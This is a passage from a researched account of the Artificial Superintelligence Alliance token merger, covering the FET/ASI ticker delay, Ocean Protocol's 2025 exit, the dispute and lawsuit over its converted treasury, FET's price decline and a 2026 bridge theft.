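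The Alliance based the rate on average prices over 30 days and fixed it before the announcement, so that a sudden jump in either token could not distort it. The founders had used a single day's prices for their own merger. With 10 billion CUDOS in existence, the CUDOS merger would create about 88.9 million new FET and bring the total to about 2.72 billion.

CUDOS holders also had less freedom to refuse than OCEAN holders. The CUDOS blockchain was to shut down and merge into Fetch.ai's, and balances on it would convert automatically. But exchange customers had to withdraw their CUDOS to private wallets before the exchanges delisted it.

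The vote ran from 19 to 24 September. Only people who had staked FET could take part in Fetch.ai's votes in April, but this time anyone holding FET in a private wallet on Ethereum, Cardano or BNB Chain could vote too. People with FET on an exchange or in a trading pool could not, and those who held only AGIX could no longer vote. The Alliance planned to open the Cardano conversion tool on 14 September, which would give AGIX holders there five days to convert before the Alliance recorded who was eligible. The proposal passed, according to Datawallet's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI)*.

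### Why the token is still called FET

Under the June 2024 plan, the Alliance would begin Phase 2 by creating the ASI token on several blockchains and opening new migration contracts to convert FET one for one and AGIX and OCEAN at their usual rates. Fetch.ai's network would become the ASI network, and all FET on it, including staked FET, would switch automatically to ASI. Bridges would connect the different versions of the token, and exchanges would then move their markets from FET to ASI.

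Osmosis, a decentralised exchange linked to Fetch.ai's blockchain, prepared for the merger by planning a pool where its users could swap FET for ASI one for one. Its proposal, *Approve allASI as Migration Mechanic* (2024), passed in July with about 95 per cent of the vote. The proposal also explains that Fetch.ai would rename its blockchain from fet-1 to asi-1, which would break its existing links with other blockchains, and that all these links would need renewing.

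By the time the Alliance declared Phase 1 complete, it was describing a smaller Phase 2, which it now called "post-merger integration". It promised holders on other blockchains tools for moving to FET, not to a new ASI token. The last step was only a change of ticker, which would come "in due time once alignment of all needed third parties is achieved". The Block reported in October 2025 that nobody had ever created a new contract for the ASI token and that FET had just taken on the Alliance's name.

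The ticker has not changed since. Datawallet wrote in mid-2026 that the Alliance had never completed the switch and that traders still speculated about it. CoinDesk gives the date of Phase 2 as "TBD". On 27 November 2026, InsideBitcoins' *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (FET) Price, Chart & Market Cap* listed the token under the Alliance's name and FET's ticker, with 2.71 billion issued and a price of about 12.5 cents. EconoTimes' *Bybit Lists FETUSDT Perpetual With Leverage Available Up to 75x* (2026) reported that a week later the exchange Bybit used FET's ticker for a new futures contract on the token, FETUSDT.

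The Alliance says the change is delayed because it needs third parties to act together. This is plausible, since exchanges, wallet makers and linked blockchains would all have to do some work for little gain. But the Alliance knew this when it promised the change for mid-July 2024, and it has not said which parties are causing the delay.

FET holders have lost little from the delay, since each FET was always going to be exchanged for one ASI token. AGIX and OCEAN holders who followed advice to wait have fared worse. In April 2026, *FET, OCEAN, and AGIX will merge into ASI*, a help page from the wallet maker Exodus, still said that customers with AGIX or OCEAN didn't need to do anything until Phase 2 launched. Anyone who had followed that advice since July 2024 still held tokens that Binance had stopped trading nearly two years earlier.

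## Ocean Protocol's exit and the dispute over converted tokens, 2025 and 2026

On 1 July 2025, a year after Phase 1 began, Ocean's community treasury exchanged 661 million OCEAN for about 286 million FET. Ocean had set aside the OCEAN tokens for rewards and other incentives. Most of the FET moved to an exchange or a trading firm over the next few months. The Ocean Protocol Foundation left the Alliance on 9 October. Fetch.ai accuses Ocean's founders of secretly selling tokens they had promised to the community. Ocean replies that the tokens belonged to a separate body that never signed the merger agreement.

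### The conversion of July 2025

Neither side denies that the conversion took place. CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures* reports that, according to the later lawsuit, 661,218,319 OCEAN became 286,456,967.46 FET. This matches the fixed rate of 0.433226 FET per OCEAN, so the treasury got the same terms as everyone else.

Fetch.ai had promised that OCEAN holders could convert to FET at any time, and its plan to mint 611 million FET for them covered the entire OCEAN supply, including the treasury. The dispute is therefore more about who controlled the tokens and what they were free to do with the FET than about the conversion itself.

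Holders had converted about 81 per cent of the OCEAN supply, or some 1.14 billion tokens, to FET by October 2025, according to figures from Ocean that The Block reported. The treasury accounted for 58 per cent of the converted tokens. All other holders together had about 750 million OCEAN and converted roughly 480 million, or 64 per cent. The other 270 million remained at 37,334 addresses.

Bubblemaps, a blockchain analysis company, traced the treasury's FET. It valued the 286 million tokens at $191 million and found that the owners had split them across several addresses, according to the crypto news outlet Unchained. By 14 October, nearly 270 million FET, worth $120 million, had gone to Binance or to an over-the-counter provider, a firm that arranges large trades privately. A week later, Onchain Lens, another wallet tracker, reported in a post that a wallet linked to Ocean had sent 16.05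 million FET to Binance. Together, these transfers account for almost all of the treasury's FET. Bubblemaps (2025) lists the Onchain Lens post on its page about the case.

Owners usually send tokens to an exchange to sell them, but the transfer does not prove a sale. The lawsuit alleges sales of about 263 million FET, while Ocean put the money raised at about $22.4 million, according to the ASI Alliance's open note. If 263 million FET had sold for that amount, the average price would have been 8.5 cents. FET was worth about 67 cents at the time of the conversion, based on Bubblemaps' valuation, and 26 cents on 21 October. Perhaps much of the FET was still unsold when Ocean gave its figure, the buyers got a very large discount, or the figure left out some of the proceeds.

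### Ocean leaves the Alliance

The Ocean Protocol Foundation withdrew its directors from Superintelligence Alliance Ltd, the Alliance's company, and resigned as a member with immediate effect. It said it wanted its own funding and token economics, more flexibility for holders, and a way to shrink the supply of OCEAN. Companies spun out of Ocean's technology would use part of their profits to buy and burn OCEAN. The foundation also said it had secured all the money for future development, and it invited exchanges that had dropped OCEAN to consider relisting it.

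The new plan did not help people who had already swapped their OCEAN for FET, since they could not convert back at the fixed rate. To benefit from Ocean's buybacks, they had to sell their FET and buy OCEAN at the market price.

At first, the Alliance said that "transitions are natural" and that Ocean's departure would not affect its core technology, and Fetch.ai said the Alliance had always been based on voluntary cooperation. But by the next day, Sheikh was complaining that Ocean had left without warning or discussion.

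The company's remaining directors then took a harder line, saying in Artificial Superintelligence Alliance's *From the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD* that Ocean appeared to have breached its contracts with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET. They objected mainly to Ocean's public promotion of a separate listing for OCEAN, which they blamed for hurting the token price, and did not mention the treasury's FET. They announced that they would suspend OCEAN's migration contract, which they called the "conversion bridge", until Ocean had clarified its intentions.

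### Whose tokens were they?

Fetch.ai's side relies largely on Ocean's earlier statements, especially its 2023 note, which described the treasury's tokens as community incentives. In the same note, Ocean reported sending another 77.8 million OCEAN to a wallet belonging to OceanDAO, which had given out grants. Under the Vision Paper, the incentive tokens would still serve as community incentives after the merger, and the ASI Alliance says all three founding members agreed to this.

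According to the lawsuit, Ocean's founders created a Cayman Islands entity called Ocean Expeditions on 27 June 2025. They moved OceanDAO's assets there within days and began converting them around 1 July. Sheikh wrote that, in his opinion, people would call this a "rug pull" if a standalone project had done it. In a rug pull, insiders sell out and leave other investors with a nearly worthless token.

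Ocean published its main denial on 27 October. Okoth (2025) reported in *Ocean Protocol Denies Token Theft Allegations as ASI Alliance Rift Deepens* that the foundation called Sheikh's statements "false, misleading, and libelous". It said that neither OceanDAO nor Ocean Expeditions had signed the token merger agreement, so neither owed the Alliance anything. It also said that Ocean Expeditions owns the treasury and holds it solely for the benefit of Ocean's community. The next day Bruce Pon began answering the accusations one at a time in a series of posts, starting with Sheikh's complaint that the treasury had spread its FET across 30 wallets.

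Ocean also accuses its partners of draining the market for FET by minting and selling tokens themselves. The Alliance did plan to mint new FET, including 88.9 million to admit CUDOS. But those tokens were for CUDOS holders, and minting them does not show that Fetch.ai or SingularityNET sold large amounts.

Ocean's argument about ownership is a fairly good defense against the charge of theft, but not against the charge of misleading people. Someone can own tokens outright and still have promised to spend them in a particular way. The Vision Paper is also a problem for Ocean, because if OceanDAO was really independent, the foundation had no right to agree with its partners on what would happen to OceanDAO's tokens. Ocean could reply that the paper described a plan and was not binding.

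There is also reason to doubt that OceanDAO was independent. According to Ocean, Pon is the sole director of Ocean Expeditions and one of several people who hold the keys to its wallet. The ASI Alliance asked which votes OceanDAO had held since its grants programme, who had chosen the keyholders, and whether the community had voted to approve the conversion or the sales. If no such votes took place, OceanDAO was not functioning as a DAO. The Alliance also asked Ocean to publish the owners of Ocean Expeditions and to accept a review by neutral members of the community.

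On 21 October Sheikh offered $250,000 to anyone who could identify OceanDAO's keyholders and their connections to the foundation, so Fetch.ai apparently did not have all of this information either.

If Ocean is right that the treasury's keyholders never signed the merger agreement, Fetch.ai and SingularityNET went ahead in 2024 without a binding promise from the people who controlled about half of all OCEAN. The partners could have dealt with this at the time by asking the keyholders to sign, or to lock the tokens in a contract that released them only as rewards.

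SingularityNET has been less combative than Fetch.ai. Goertzel told CryptoSlate that some of Ocean's actions had "very unpleasantly surprised" him, but that he would leave the legal side to the lawyers.

### The settlement offer and the lawsuit

On 23 October 2025 Sheikh offered to drop all legal claims if Ocean returned the 286 million FET to the community, and said he would send Ocean a formal proposal. The next day the crypto news outlet Cointelegraph posted that Ocean "will return" about $120 million in FET to settle the dispute. The headline of bitbank's *Fetch.aiとOcean Protocol、1億2,000万ドル相当のFETトークン返還で合意* also announced an agreement, but the article described only Sheikh's conditional offer. Ocean had not agreed to return anything, and it issued a denial three days later.

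On 4 November, Fetch.ai and three token holders sued the Ocean Protocol Foundation, Ocean Expeditions, OceanDAO, Bruce Pon, Trent McConaghy and Christina Pon in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. The case, *Fetch Compute, Inc. v. Pon* (No. 1:25-cv-09210), is a proposed class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of a larger group.

The plaintiffs allege fraud, conspiracy, breach of contract and violations of New York consumer law. They say that Ocean falsely described OceanDAO as "fully decentralized and autonomous" although a small group could move its tokens at will. They also say that holders relied on Ocean's promises when they voted for the merger and decided to buy, keep or convert tokens. They claim they lost money because the sales pushed down the price of FET and because the funds for community rewards were gone. They want damages, cancellation of the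 agreements, and the profits from the alleged scheme.

Preston Byrne, the foundation's lawyer, called the suit "very strange" and said it seemed meant more for social media than for winning in court. OceanDAO's legal form may not protect the defendants, however. CryptoSlate notes that American courts have treated DAOs as unincorporated associations when they could identify the people in control. Such an association has no company behind it, but others can sometimes still sue it.

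In their first major challenge to the case, on 25 February 2026, the co-founders and an associated organisation argued that the New York court had no jurisdiction over defendants based in Romania and Germany, or over the decentralised organisation, according to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al*. If Judge Dale E. Ho agrees, the case against them could end in New York without any finding on whether they misled anyone, and the plaintiffs might have to start again in another country. Law360 listed no ruling as of May 2026. No ruling or settlement has been reported since, and no court has yet decided whose account of the treasury is correct.

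### The FET left for OCEAN holders

When Ocean left, about 110 million of the FET minted for OCEAN holders remained. Ocean says the merger agreement still obliges Fetch.ai to put 110.9 million FET into the migration contract. That would cover nearly all of the roughly 117 million FET needed to convert the remaining 270 million OCEAN.

A proposal on Fetch.ai's network called for burning these tokens instead. According to its text, reproduced in Polkachu's *Burn Remaining 110 Million FET Tokens*, Fetch.ai does not owe the tokens to anyone, although they were never in the migration contract. The proposal's main argument is that Ocean's exit cancelled the agreement, so the tokens no longer have a purpose. Burning them would also cut the FET supply by about 4 per cent and prevent anyone from selling them later.

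The proposal also claims that burning the tokens would not harm OCEAN holders, who would stay in Ocean's ecosystem "as if the alliance never existed". This is hard to accept, because some holders may have kept or bought OCEAN after Fetch.ai promised them there was no deadline, and they had no part in the foundation's decision to leave. Whether they would lose money depends on the market, since the right to convert has value only when 0.433226 FET costs more than one OCEAN.

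According to the proposal, Ocean's side does not need to be consulted because Ocean had never held a vote. But the foundation was responsible for the lack of a vote in 2024, which makes it a strange reason to deny the holders a say again, especially over tokens that Fetch.ai had minted for them.

The result of the vote is unclear, but the tokens probably still exist. The total supply after the CUDOS merger was to be about 2.72 billion FET, and burning the tokens would have reduced it to about 2.61 billion. In late November 2026, InsideBitcoins still reported a supply of 2.71 billion.

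Conversion of OCEAN appears to be closed, as the Alliance has not announced an end to the October 2025 suspension. In May 2026 its FAQ, *What does this mean for my $OCEAN tokens?*, still included a promise of 0.433226 ASI tokens for each OCEAN, but this text is probably out of date. In November 2026 Ocean Protocol gave the OCEAN supply as about 268 million, almost the same as the 270 million left at the time of the exit. It lists six places to trade the token and does not mention converting it to FET.

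### The fall in FET's price

FET has lost about 96 per cent of its value since the partners set the conversion rates. Two of the prices below are approximate because they are calculated from the dollar values that Bubblemaps and Onchain Lens gave for known amounts of FET.

| Date | Price of one FET | Change from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2024, snapshot for the merger | $2.82 | |
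| 1 July 2024, start of Phase 1 | $1.38 | −51% |
| July 2025, treasury's conversion | $0.67 | −51% |
| 21 October 2025, after Ocean's exit | $0.26 | −61% |
| 27 November 2026 | $0.125 | −52% |

The plaintiffs blame Ocean for the fall in FET's price. They say the treasury sold more than 10 per cent of the circulating supply, and that the constant prospect of further sales also kept buyers away. The timing gives them some support, since FET fell faster between July and October 2025 than in the much longer periods before and after. Sales on that scale probably lowered the price.

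But FET had already lost three quarters of its starting value before the treasury owned any, and it halved again in the year after most of the treasury's tokens had reached exchanges and trading firms. Ocean's announcement had little immediate effect, with The Block reporting a fall of around 3.8 per cent after the news. The whole crypto market crashed on 10 October 2025, one day after the exit, which makes it even harder to tell how much of the autumn's loss Ocean caused. Ocean's sales may explain much of the fall in those months, but they cannot explain most of the decline since March 2024.

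Okoth reported in late October 2025 that OCEAN was also down, by 87 per cent from its peak, compared with a 92 per cent fall for FET from its March high. The fixed rate had tied the two tokens together for most of that time, so the similar losses are weak evidence of which project investors preferred.

### The theft of September 2026

In September 2026 a thief took 8.7 million FET from a bridge that Fetch.ai used to move tokens between blockchains, and also created 900 million AGIX and large amounts of other tokens without permission. *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET* (Toon, 2026) reports that the thief made about $2.25 million, more than half of it from the FET. Neither Toon nor White, in *Single attacker steals $2.25 million from three crypto projects*, reports any loss from the merger's migration contracts. The theft could still complicate the merger,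 because the Alliance had promised to exchange AGIX for FET indefinitely, and the unauthorised AGIX amount to 45 per cent of that token's old maximum supply.

The thief's sale of FET lowered the price by about 5 per cent. Ocean's treasury allegedly sold thirty times as many tokens, so the plaintiffs are probably right that its sales noticeably lowered the price, though they took place over months instead of hours.

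### Joint work since the merger

When Ocean left, it said it had worked closely with the other members over the previous year on integrating their technology, and on podcasts and events such as the Superintelligence Summit and ETHGlobal NYC. The most ambitious joint project, the blockchain ASI:Chain, was still only planned in February 2026, according to *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (Noda, 2026). There is little public evidence that the members have finished building an AI system together, and none that they have come close to superintelligence.
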